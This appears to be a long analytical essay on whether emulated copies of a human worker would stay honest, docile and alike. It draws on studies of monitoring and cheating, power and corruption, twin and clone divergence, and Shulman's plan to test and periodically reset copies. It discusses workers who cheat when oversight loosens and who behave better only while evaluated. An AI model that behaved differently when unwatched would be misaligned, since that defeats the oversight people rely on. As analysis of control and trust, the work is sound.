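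Losing the job could matter far more or far less to a copy of Ruth than it has to any employee. It would matter enormously if dismissal meant deletion, and hardly at all if a dismissed copy could retire in comfort. Ruth's fifteen years with a mortgage to pay show how she behaves between those extremes.

The bank's averages also don't show which employees changed. Employees were absent about 1.6 more days on average over the 40 weeks after probation. Everyone may have taken a day or two more, or one employee in ten may have taken sixteen more while the rest took no extra days. A firm that copies a single employee would want to know which of these happened.

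### Cheating when nobody seems to check

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor, describes an experiment at an American telephone fundraising company. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. To catch false reports, the company phoned some of the supposed donors. For the experiment, headquarters secretly varied how many of the false pledges it reported back to the call centres, but kept counting all the ones it found. Callers therefore saw monitoring tighten or loosen, while the researchers could measure the cheating either way.

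A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when monitoring seemed to fall, as economists would expect of people who weigh the gains from cheating against the risk. Many others did not respond at all. Callers who considered their employer unfair and uncaring tended to react most to looser monitoring.

Callers' opinions of the company may not cause their cheating, since people inclined to cheat may also be quicker to call an employer unfair. If their opinions do cause it, honesty at work depends partly on the employee's relationship with the firm, which the firm could damage without changing anyone's character. Ruth may be honest when alone because the firm has treated her decently. A copy of her that wakes up as the firm's property, with no pay and no way to leave, may see the firm differently.

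A change in rewards can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers, who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Workers paid for their performance relative to each other produced more than those on a fixed wage, but they also cheated a good deal and sabotaged their co-workers. Caplan's example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output is an extreme version of this scheme. A copy could escape that threat by working harder or by making the others do worse.

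### Whether power changes people or frees them

Many of the firm's copies would have authority over other copies, and Ruth has hardly ever been in charge of anyone. Psychologists have two main accounts of what power might do to her.

According to one account, power changes people. In 1972 David Kipnis asked students to manage a simulated business. Some could reward and punish their workers, for example by changing their pay, while others could only persuade them. The workers were fictional, and their output was the same for every manager. Students who could reward and punish tried to influence the workers more often than the other students did, thought less of their work, took more credit for it and preferred to keep more distance from them.

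Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that powerful people focus on what they want and act with less restraint because they have plenty of rewards within reach and little to fear from others. People without power watch for threats and hold back. If they are right, some of what an employer takes for a docile personality is a response to having someone else control one's income.

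The other account is that power lets people act on the traits they already have. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) seated students either in a professor's chair or in the guest's chair across the desk, then let them divide tasks between themselves and another student who had not yet arrived. In the professor's chair, students who tend to look after other people's needs took on more of the work, and students who think of relationships as an exchange of favours left more of it to the other person. In 2008 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who felt powerful conformed less to others' opinions and relied more on their own inclinations.

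If power changes people, a kind manager and a selfish one should both become more selfish. If power instead lets people act on traits they already have, the kind manager may become kinder while the selfish one gets worse, so the gap between them should widen. In the first case, choosing a better person to copy wouldn't solve the problem, so the firm should limit how much power any copy gets. In the second, a better choice would help a great deal, but the firm would have to find out which traits Ruth has kept hidden.

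The view that power changes people overlaps with the view that it reveals them, because someone who loses their inhibitions both acts differently and shows more of what was there before. Keltner and colleagues' theory fits either view, and the review *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) cites it in support of the second.

### Experiments that ask people to remember power

DeCelles and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, or how central being moral is to their self-image. In the laboratory experiment in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), students wrote about either a time they had power or an ordinary day. They could then take up to ten points from a pool they shared with others. Taking more points gave them a better chance of winning a prize, but if everyone took too many, nobody could win.

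Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whether their moral identity was strong or weak. Among students who wrote about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern. These results favour the second account and are encouraging for a firm that can find somebody with a strong moral identity.

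The laboratory result depends on the essay, however, and writing about power has not reliably made people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. In the first, recalling an experience of power did not significantly change how powerful people felt, and in the second, neither did exposure to words about power. If the method doesn't make people feel powerful, it can't show how power affects them. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that online workers widely dislike the recall task, that it did not improve their mood as expected, and that another way of manipulating power worked better.

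Replications have also given little support to a related claim. Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported in 2012 that feeling powerful made people substantially better at golf and darts. Later researchers ran five replications with 603 people, using golf and other tasks, and found an average effect of .09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −.07 to .22).

Galinsky and other defenders of the recall method answered with four experiments on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour. The effects of recalling power shrank or reversed when people found it hard to think of an occasion. This could explain some of the failures, since some groups of participants may have more such memories than others. But unless researchers measure how easily people remember, the same explanation could be used to excuse any failure. The method is least suited to people like Ruth, who have seldom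 had any power.

The survey by DeCelles and colleagues doesn't depend on the essay, but it can't show that power caused anything. People who behave selfishly at work may gain power by doing so, or may feel more powerful because they get what they want. The best evidence comes from experiments that give randomly chosen people real power over other people's money.

### Power over real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments of this kind with Swiss business students. In the first, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one anonymous decision about how to share money with followers in the same room. They could leave the starting amounts alone, make them more equal, or take 50 extra points, which cost their followers a total of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their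 followers 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose one of the selfish options.

| Leader's options | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39% | 61% |
| Four | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds those 72 also received the more selfish fourth option. The others kept one follower and three options throughout. The next table gives the estimated chance that a leader made a selfish choice in all five rounds of a stage.

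| Stage | Leaders who gained power | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 14% |
| Second | 25% | 13% |
| Third | 39% | 15% |

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among these leaders, 81 percent of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those who gained none. An employer who asked Ruth how a good manager ought to behave would therefore learn little about her own conduct.

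In ordinary life, selfish people may seek power, so it is hard to tell whether power made them selfish. Choosing at random who gets power removes this problem. It also resembles the position of Ruth's copies, since the firm could put them in charge whether or not Ruth ever wanted to manage anyone.

Whether these leaders changed is less clear. The increase in the second stage, when leaders gained only followers, fell just short of statistical significance. Selfishness also looked less harmful in that stage, because three followers lost 20 points each instead of one losing 60. The large increase came in the third stage, when the most a leader could gain from a selfish choice tripled.

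Someone whose character stays the same could behave like this. If breaking the group's rule would make a leader feel bad, and avoiding that feeling is worth 100 points to the leader, the leader will turn down 50 extra points and accept 150. An observer would see an honest person become corrupt, although the leader's threshold was 100 points all along. Bendahan and colleagues suggest instead that power lowers the threshold by making it less uncomfortable to break a rule. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the leaders who gained the most power also faced the largest temptation.

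A later experiment, again with real money, separately varied how many followers and how many options leaders had. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way, and that having more options enabled leaders to behave selfishly. The first result suggests that power can change how people think. The second could also occur simply because people take more when more is on offer.

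Bendahan and colleagues had measured their leaders' personalities several weeks earlier. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not detectably weaken the effect of power. If the more honest leaders started out less selfish and changed about as much as the others, they would still have ended up less selfish than others with the same power. An honesty questionnaire could then help the firm choose between Ruth and Paul, even though both would behave worse in charge than their records suggested.

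The results for conscientiousness are more worrying. More conscientious leaders increased their selfish choices faster over the game, much as more conscientious contestants on the French game show gave stronger shocks. Bendahan and colleagues are reluctant to interpret their result because the estimate combines leaders who gained power with leaders who didn't. Perhaps conscientious students just worked harder at earning money, which was the game's only task. Still, these results don't suggest that conscientiousness protects people against the temptations of power.

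Power increased selfish choices more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) also studied people with different testosterone levels, on the view that the hormone may predispose some of them to misuse power. An emulation has no blood to carry hormones, so its engineers would have to decide how much of testosterone's effect to reproduce, and a mistake might become apparent only after a copy had been given authority.

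### Personality after promotion

The games lasted about an hour, but a promotion can last for decades. An American panel and an Australian panel included employees who became supervisors and were still supervisors at the next survey. Researchers matched each of them with up to two people who never became supervisors but were similar at the start in age, sex, education, income and personality.

| | United States | Australia |
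|---|---|---|
| Promoted employees | 90 | 431 |
| Matched employees | 161 | 818 |
| Length of study | about 20 years | 8 years |
| Extra rise in conscientiousness after promotion | .37 standard deviations | .12 standard deviations |

Becoming a supervisor had no detectable effect on how emotional stability changed in either country. In the Australian data, the rise in conscientiousness accompanied a rise in job demands, such as having to work fast. This fits the theory that behaviour a job requires every day gradually becomes part of a person's character. Ruth's imagined carelessness when in charge of others would be unusual, if these averages are a guide.

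The researchers also checked whether people were promoted because they were already becoming more conscientious, and found no sign of it. But they counted only people who kept their supervisory jobs until the last survey. Someone who became careless after a promotion and lost the job would not appear among the 90 or the 431, so the study could overstate the benefits of promotion. Participants also rated themselves, and a new manager may feel obliged to describe themselves as organised.

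The panel and game results are compatible, because a supervisor can become more orderly and still take more than a fair share. Most supervisors also have managers who would notice if they did, whereas the leaders in the games had nobody above them. A copy of Ruth in charge of a thousand others might become both more diligent and less restrained, and a firm that measured only the copy's output would notice the improvement before the loss of restraint.

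### What obedience without power can show

Docility is the harder trait to predict, because people show it mainly towards those who have power over them. Ruth has obeyed her managers for fifteen years. Some clerks with such a record would still defer to the firm if they had power, and others obey only because they have none. If both kinds obey equally well in a junior job, the firm can't tell from Ruth's record which kind she is. If it thought the two equally likely before looking at her record, it should still think so afterwards, however long the record is.

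Selecting for obedience could even mislead the firm. Somebody who wants power has good reason to please the people who grant it, and may obey more carefully than a colleague who doesn't care about promotion. Mischel gives the example of a man who is friendly to his superiors and aggressive to his subordinates. He would pass his superiors' tests because he behaves well towards them.

Few people are completely powerless, so the argument is too strong if it means that an ordinary life tells us nothing. Ruth may have trained a junior clerk, covered for her manager in August or looked after the petty cash. Small tests like these carry information. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, how selfishly people played a brief game when nobody was in charge helped to predict how they later began as leaders, and so did their answers to the honesty questionnaire. Moral identity may also help, although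 the experimental evidence for it depends on the essay method.

A long record can make such evidence strong. Suppose one kind of clerk has a 99 percent chance of getting through a year in charge of the petty cash without stealing, and another kind has an 80 percent chance. The first kind has an 86 percent chance of fifteen honest years (.99¹⁵), and the second has about a 3.5 percent chance (.80¹⁵). If the firm initially thought Ruth was equally likely to be either kind, fifteen honest years should make it about 96 percent sure that she is the first.

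A clean record with petty cash is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest clerk would be tempted by petty cash. If the dishonest clerk would never risk a job for twenty pounds but would steal a million, honest and dishonest clerks have the same clean record, and the firm is back to even odds on which kind it has. Ruth's conduct with the cash box involved only small sums, and a copy of her with control of the payroll would face a much larger temptation.

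## Identical twins, cloned animals and the divergence of copies

If the firm found a clerk it could trust with the payroll, it would still need to know whether a million copies of that clerk would stay equally trustworthy or grow into rather different people. Identical twins and cloned animals show how different individuals can become when they start with the same genes.

### What twin studies measure

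Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg that splits in two. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, their extra genetic similarity is the most likely reason.

*Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) combined 62 results from more than 100,000 people. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. The average estimate was .40 overall, .47 in twin studies and .22 in family and adoption studies. A second paper titled *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) averaged the correlations between relatives in the same studies. Identical twins raised together correlated .47 and fraternal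 twins .20. Across 35 samples, the correlation for identical twins ranged from .37 to .60.

If genes and a shared home are the only things that make twins alike, a simple calculation gives the heritability:

identical twins' correlation = genes + home

fraternal twins' correlation = half of genes + home

The difference between the two correlations, .27, is half the effect of genes, so genes would account for .54 of the variance. That can't be quite right, because it is more than the correlation between identical twins, and the home would have to contribute −.07. Bratko and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that some genes have effects only in combination. Parents pass on single genes and not whole combinations, so identical twins would be much more alike than any other relatives. This would also explain the low estimates from families. Identical twins are the relevant relatives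 for the firm, because copies of Ruth would also share the effects of whole combinations.

*Nuanced HEXACO* gives newer estimates for single questionnaire items in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The median heritability was between .25 and .33, lower than for whole traits, as expected, since single answers are noisier. The median effect of a shared home was zero in all four countries.

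*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains that twin studies also assume identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. This probably isn't strictly true, though the resulting error seems modest. The firm can mostly ignore the dispute, because it affects how much of the .47 correlation between identical twins is attributed to genes, not the size of the correlation.

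### Twins raised in different homes

A few identical twins grow up apart, usually because different families adopted them. Bratko and colleagues found three studies of such pairs.

| Country | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | .52 |
| United Kingdom | 38 | .56 |
| Sweden | 95 | .28 |

The combined estimate for twins raised apart is .45, almost the same as for twins raised together. Growing up in the same home apparently did little to make twins alike, so copies of Ruth in different offices might not come to differ much more than copies in the same office.

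The evidence for this is thin. There are only 177 pairs, the largest study found about half the correlation of the other two, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .27 to .62. The twins' homes also probably differed much less than the lives a firm could give its copies. Both twins of a pair lived through the same decades, went to school and had adults looking after them, while a firm could have one copy supervise a thousand others.

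### How large the gap between twins is

A correlation of .47 may sound as though identical twins are about half as different as strangers, but the difference between them is larger than that. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a trait in the population and *r* the correlation between the two members of a pair. The variance of the gap between their scores is

*s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2*s*²(1 − *r*)

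and its standard deviation is *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). For twins who correlate .50, this is exactly 1.00*s*.

| Pair | Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 1.41*s* |
| Fraternal twins | .20 | 1.26*s* |
| Identical twins | .47 | 1.03*s* |
| A pair correlated .80 | .80 | 0.63*s* |
| A pair correlated .95 | .95 | 0.32*s* |

The typical gap in trait scores between identical twins is only about 27 percent smaller than the gap between two people picked at random. Even with a correlation of .95, which most psychologists would consider superb, the gap would still be more than a fifth of the gap between strangers.

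If Ruth is two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the correlation between identical twins is .47, an identical twin of hers would on average be 0.94 standard deviations above (.47 × 2). Assuming a bell curve, the twin would have about a one in seven chance of being less conscientious than the average person. Hiring the twin unseen would be a fairly good bet, but the twin would probably be less conscientious than Ruth.

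Some of this gap comes from measurement error in the questionnaire. Correcting for the reliability of .84 estimated earlier for conscientiousness would raise the twin correlation from .47 to about .56 (.47 / .84). That lowers the chance that the twin is below average, but the chance is still too high for a firm to ignore.

### Why identical twins differ

Researchers use the term "non-shared environment" for whatever makes family members differ, apart from their genes. The name is misleading because the term covers everything left over, including measurement error, mutations that arise after the embryo splits, and chance changes in how the twins' genes work. For identical twins, it accounts for about 53 percent of the variance (1 − .47). With a reliability of .84, measurement error would make up 16 of those 53 percentage points, leaving 37 for real differences.

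In 1987 Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels suggested that siblings differ because different things happen to them, such as an illness or a different group of friends. Turkheimer and Mary Waldron later reviewed 43 studies that measured such experiences. Turkheimer (2000) reports in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* that the non-shared environment accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes, but the measured differences between siblings' experiences typically explained less than 2 percent.

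An event can happen to both twins and still make them different. If their parents divorce, one twin might take over the household bills and become more careful, while the other stays away from home and becomes less careful. The divorce counts towards the non-shared environment because it made the twins different, but a researcher looking for experiences that only one twin had would miss it.

Turkheimer thinks the larger reason is that events have no consistent effects. A divorce affects a person differently depending on everything that happened to them before, and it changes what happens to them next. Thousands of small influences could then add up to a large difference between twins, even though no single kind of event predicts much. Plomin and Daniels had called this possibility a "gloomy prospect", and Turkheimer concludes that it is true.

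In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) now takes a similar view of research on mental illness, where a thirty-year search has found no systematic causes. He adds that the causes may be noise in the body's processes, or each person's individual way of seeing the same experience, rather than events. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* reports that efforts to identify the causes, including by asking why identical twins differ, have "largely come up empty-handed".

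If these researchers are right, the firm could not keep its copies alike by removing a few causes of difference, because nobody has identified those causes. But the timing of the noise matters a great deal, since chance events while a brain is growing would make twins differ but would not affect copies of an adult. Human studies can hardly separate early noise from later experience, but animal experiments can get closer.

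### Mice in one enclosure

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 experiment by Julia Freund and colleagues. They took 40 four-week-old female mice, so inbred that they were almost genetically identical, and kept them for three months in one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers calculated how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure, a measure they called roaming entropy. A mouse that kept to a few favourite places had a low score, even if it moved around a lot within them.

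The mice differed a little at the start and far more by the end, with the variance of their cumulative scores rising 22-fold between the first quarter and the last. Much of this rise could come from the method, because the scores were running totals. If every mouse had kept the same score in all four quarters, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would have risen 16-fold. But Freund and colleagues report that the differences that emerged later far outweighed the early ones, so the mice had not simply kept their initial differences. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a follow-up with 38 mice, averaged the scores within each period, which avoids the problem, and still found that differences between individuals grew. Some mice kept exploring widely for twelve weeks, while others gradually settled down.

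In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory (a correlation of .46). Exploring may have increased neuron growth, or the new neurons may have led the mice to explore more. If both are true, a small early difference could grow by itself. Something similar might happen to two copies of Ruth if one got more interesting work in the first week.

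### Cloned fish, alone from birth

Mice that live together have different companions and fights, so their surroundings are never quite the same. The Amazon molly, an all-female species of small freshwater fish, allows a stricter test because its young are clones of their mother and need no care after birth.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated some clonal mollies at birth and kept others in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before separating them. At seven weeks, they filmed each of the 94 fish four times in an empty arena and measured how far it swam. Among fish isolated from birth, about 30 percent of the variation in distance was between individuals, meaning that some fish reliably swam further than others. Time spent in a group had no detectable effect on these differences. The clones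 also varied about as much as fish of a related non-clonal species.

For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds of daylight for their first 70 days to find out when the differences begin. On the first day of life, differences between individuals already accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in swimming speed. These differences grew each week, and a fish's speed in its first week helped predict its speed in the tenth.

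Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, repeated the tracking with 107 mollies over four weeks and found that individual differences were small at birth and then grew. Most of the variation in swimming speed was between the young of different mothers, even though the mothers were also clones. Gallagher and colleagues had more mothers and more fish than the earlier study, so they could better separate a mother's influence from a fish's own individuality. Both studies found that clones grow further apart with age, but the earlier one found more of the difference already present on the first day.

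### Chance in the wiring of a fly's brain

Fruit flies show most clearly how chance variation early in development can affect behaviour. Researchers let flies walk one at a time on a platform between two black stripes they could not reach. Some flies walked nearly straight from one stripe towards the other, while others meandered. Each fly behaved much the same when tested days later (correlations of about .75). Inbred flies varied as much as ordinary ones. When the researchers bred from the straightest walkers and from those that meandered most, the two groups' offspring did not differ, so flies don't seem to inherit the habit.

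The researchers then examined the brains of 103 flies. One group of cells in the visual system connects unevenly to the left and right sides of the brain, and how unevenly depends largely on chance during development. The more lopsided the wiring, the straighter the fly walked (a correlation of −.67 between lopsidedness and the width of the path). When the researchers silenced these cells, the correlation vanished. The wiring does not change in adult flies, so this individual difference is set before adulthood. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* finds that much smaller differences, at the connections between smell cells, are similarly linked to which of two unpleasant odours a fly chooses.

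An exact copy of an adult fly would have the same lopsided wiring and should walk the same kind of path, while a fly that shared only its genes might not. If much of the difference between human twins also comes from chance during brain development, judging by twins would lead us to underestimate how alike copies would be.

### What copied adults share

Identical twins split within about two weeks of conception, before either has a brain, so they have no memories from before the split. Two copies of a person would start with the same fully developed brain and the same memories, so only what happened afterwards could make them differ.

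Turkheimer remarks that researchers could measure the effects of environments as precisely as those of genes if there were "identical environmental twins", people whose experiences matched moment by moment. Software could provide such twins, because two copies that started from the same saved state and received the same inputs and random numbers would never differ. The second copy would be useless as an extra worker, since it would only repeat the first one's work. Copies given different tasks would have different experiences from the first minute.

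For the first months, copies should therefore be far more alike than twins. It is less certain that they would stay so for decades. The same genes keep regulating twins' bodies throughout their lives, which may help keep their personalities similar, and an emulation might not reproduce that. Copies may also live much longer than twins, in conditions that differ far more. The correlation between copies could therefore eventually fall below that between twins, even though copies start out more alike.

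### How alike two copies would stay

A better estimate starts from how well people keep their own traits over time, for which the long-running panels give figures. Imagine that the firm scans thousands of people and makes two copies of each. Some years later, each copy's conscientiousness correlates *r* with the score of the person it came from. If we measure every score from the average, in standard deviations, then

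first copy's score = *r* × original's score + first copy's own change

second copy's score = *r* × original's score + second copy's own change

If the two copies' changes are unrelated to each other and to the original's score, the copies share only the part of their scores that comes from the original. That part accounts for *r*² of the variance in each copy's score, so the copies correlate *r*² with each other. When each copy correlates .80 with its original, two copies correlate only .64. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.63*s* between a copy and its original but 0.85*s* between two copies, because both copies have changed.

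But two copies of Ruth share a whole mind, not just a score, and parts of it that the questionnaire missed could influence both copies in the same way. For copies that start out identical and then change independently, *r*² is therefore the lowest possible correlation, and the true one may be higher. The two models of stability from the panel studies give different values. In the decay model, where everything slowly fades, the copies correlate at exactly *r*². In the stable-part model, both copies keep the 70 percent of the variance that never changes, so they continue to correlate at .70.

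| Years lived | Copy and original, decay model | Two copies, decay model | Two copies, stable-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .82 | .67 | .70 |
| 20 | .67 | .45 | .70 |
| 50 | .36 | .13 | .70 |

In the decay model, after about 14 years, two copies are no more alike than identical twins, if we use the corrected twin correlation of .56. For copies running at a thousand times human speed, those years would pass in about five days. In the stable-part model, copies stay more alike than twins. We can't tell from twin research which model is right.

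The copies' changes need not be independent, either. If *q* is the correlation between the changes in two copies, the correlation between their scores becomes

*r*² + (1 − *r*²)*q*

Shared conditions make *q* positive. If every copy works in the same kind of office and hears the same news, *q* might be .5. With an *r* of .80, the correlation between copies would then be .82 instead of .64. But *q* is negative when copies have contrasting roles. Suppose the firm puts one copy of each pair in charge of the other, and that giving orders makes a copy less careful while taking them makes it more careful. If *q* is −.5, the correlation falls to .46, about the same as for twins.

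Copies might also seek such contrasts themselves, as Hanson expects. The animal evidence on this is mixed. Living in a group did not increase the differences among Bierbach's fish. But *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* describes genetically identical mice that developed distinct profiles, such as active or social, in a large shared enclosure, and attributes this to their interactions. Surroundings may matter too. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 such mice in a rich environment with 40 in standard cages, and found that the rich environment increased individual differences in some characteristics but not others. A firm that wanted uniform copies might therefore prefer to keep them in less stimulating environments, although the isolated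 fish diverged even in bare tanks.

Contrast can make two copies change in opposite directions, but a third can't change in the opposite direction to both. Among a million copies, the average *q* can't fall noticeably below zero. Contrasting roles would therefore tend to split the workforce into groups, such as supervisors and clerks, with the copies in each group fairly alike.

### Staying alike and staying like Ruth

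Even if the copies stayed perfectly alike, they might not stay like Ruth, since all of them could change in the same way. An exact formula separates the two kinds of change. For any group of copies,

average squared distance from Ruth = (copies' average − Ruth's score)² + variance among the copies

The first term is the drift that all the copies share, and the second is their divergence from one another. Suppose Ruth's carefulness was 5.2. The total is 1 if the copies still average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and it is also 1 if every copy scores exactly 4.2. In the first case, the firm has some excellent clerks and some poor ones, with the same average quality as before. In the second, it has a million identical clerks who are all less careful than Ruth was.

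When the template is exceptional, the copies' average usually shifts and the copies also come to differ from one another. If Ruth starts two standard deviations above the human average in conscientiousness and *r* is .80, her copies will average 1.6 standard deviations above it, with a standard deviation of 0.6 among them. Their average will be 0.4 standard deviations below Ruth's starting score, and about 3,800 copies in a million will fall below the human average.

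Some causes would produce shared drift with almost no divergence. The firm scans Ruth once, so an error in the scan would be in every copy. If differences as small as those in the flies' smell cells also affect human preferences, an error that is hard to detect could change the whole workforce. A reaction that Ruth always had, such as her carelessness when in charge of others, would also produce shared drift, because it would lower the average of every copy with the same timetable by the same amount. More faithful copying would make the copies agree more closely.

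Twin studies can't detect this kind of change, because twins have no original to compare them with. Comparing copies only with one another would miss it too.

Gallagher and colleagues' fish show that a group's average behavior can change without the individuals becoming more or less different from one another. Half of the mollies lived in water carrying the scent of a predator and, twice a week, of injured fish. On average, they swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter than the fish in clean water, but they differed from one another by about as much. The researchers could detect the shift only because they had raised the other half without the scent. A firm that moved every copy of Ruth into the new life at once would have no comparison group.

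## Testing a template before copying it, and resetting the copies

A firm that had scanned Ruth could start two copies from the same moment, change one thing in the second copy's life, and compare how the two behaved. Milgram could use each participant only once, because afterwards they knew how the experiment worked. The firm could run all 23 of his versions on Ruth, each time using a copy that had not been through any of the others. Employers can't test humans this way, so a careful firm might predict its copies' behaviour much better than psychologists can predict people's.

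### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman worked out a plan along these lines in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), as part of an argument about "superorganisms". These are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The plan's first purpose is to get more work done. People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an operator could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

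The same procedure could produce workers with trusted motives. Every copy from one saved state starts with the same loyalties and dispositions, so the operator can learn about all of them by studying a few. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Experience might change a copy's values, so the operator deletes each copy after a limited time and replaces it with a new one from the tested state.

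Resetting the copies requires a template who doesn't mind deletion. Shulman expects such people exist. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. But the new traveller remembers everything up to the journey, whereas nobody remembers a deleted copy's last hour, so the template has to accept a little more than the traveller does. This requirement also narrows the firm's choice of templates. If one person in a hundred were diligent enough, one in a hundred docile enough and one in a hundred calm enough about deletion, and these qualities were unrelated, only one in a million would have all three.

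Inspecting the software is the least developed part of the plan. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive. If so, an inspector could record every signal in Ruth's emulated brain without knowing which of them meant resentment. He does suggest that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, which should be easiest between copies of one person. That might reveal what a copy is thinking now, but not how it would react to something it has never thought about.

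### Choosing the best of a million

Before it can test copies, the firm must choose someone to scan. Suppose it gives a million people a conscientiousness test and picks the highest scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score will be, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

What the firm wants is carefulness in the copies' new setting. If *r* is the correlation between test scores in ordinary life and carefulness in that setting, both in standard deviations, then

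expected carefulness in the new setting = *r* × test score

The actual value varies around the expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Since *r* is below 1, the expected value is closer to the average than the test score was, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

| Correlation between test and new setting | Expected level of the top scorer | Chance that the top scorer is below average |
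|---|---|---|
| .8 | 3.9 | less than one in a billion |
| .5 | 2.4 | 0.25% |
| .2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Assuming a correlation of .2 is not especially pessimistic. The correlations between different settings at Carleton College averaged well under .20, though those were for particular kinds of behaviour, not a person's general level.

The 16 percent is the chance that the firm has picked someone whose typical copy would be below average, in which case adding more copies would not help. The average here is for copies of people in general in the new setting, and it might itself be low.

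Testing more candidates makes little difference. The highest of eight billion scores would average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, so at a correlation of .2, testing everyone on Earth would raise the expected level in the new setting only from 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations. If the test correlated .5 with the level in the new setting, testing just a thousand candidates would give an expected level of 1.6.

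These figures assume that both quantities follow bell curves and that the same straight-line relation holds at the extremes, where researchers have almost no data. Only about one person in two million would score above 4.9. Such a person might check numbers so compulsively that they never finished any work. The figures could also be wrong in the other direction, if someone that careful stays careful whatever happens.

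The test can also fail among the highest scorers. On a short questionnaire, many people may give the most conscientious answer to every question, so the firm could not tell them apart. And if one person in 10,000 has obtained the answer key, then among a million people, about 32 would score above four standard deviations honestly and 100 would do so with the key. Only about a quarter of scores that high would be genuine.

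The firm could improve its odds by scanning several people and testing their copies. Suppose it scans the hundred highest scorers among the million people who took the questionnaire and runs a copy of each in the new setting, in a trial that correlates .8 with how careful the copies will really be there. If the questionnaire correlates only .2 with carefulness in that setting, these hundred copies will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best performer in the trial adds about 2.0, for an expected level of 2.8. Running the same trial on a hundred people picked at random, with no questionnaire, would give 2.0. So the trial raises the expected level much more than the million questionnaires do, provided that copies behave in it as they would at work.

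### Best behaviour and everyday behaviour

Psychologists have long known that people may behave differently in a test than at work. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) trace the distinction to Lee Cronbach, who separated tests of what people can do from tests of what they actually do. In his example, a suitable employee stays courteous even when she is not "on her best behaviour".

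In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this to job performance. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a period short enough to stay focused. Typical performance is how they work over a longer time without those pressures. The two differ by degree, since most jobs involve some evaluation.

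The theory is that nearly everyone tries hard under maximum conditions, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 people who spent 90 minutes comparing prices on the websites of two computer-hardware shops. The researchers blocked the quick-search function to make the task more tiring, and another eight people walked out. Participants tried harder under maximum conditions. Their effort then predicted their performance less well, while their knowledge and skill predicted it better.

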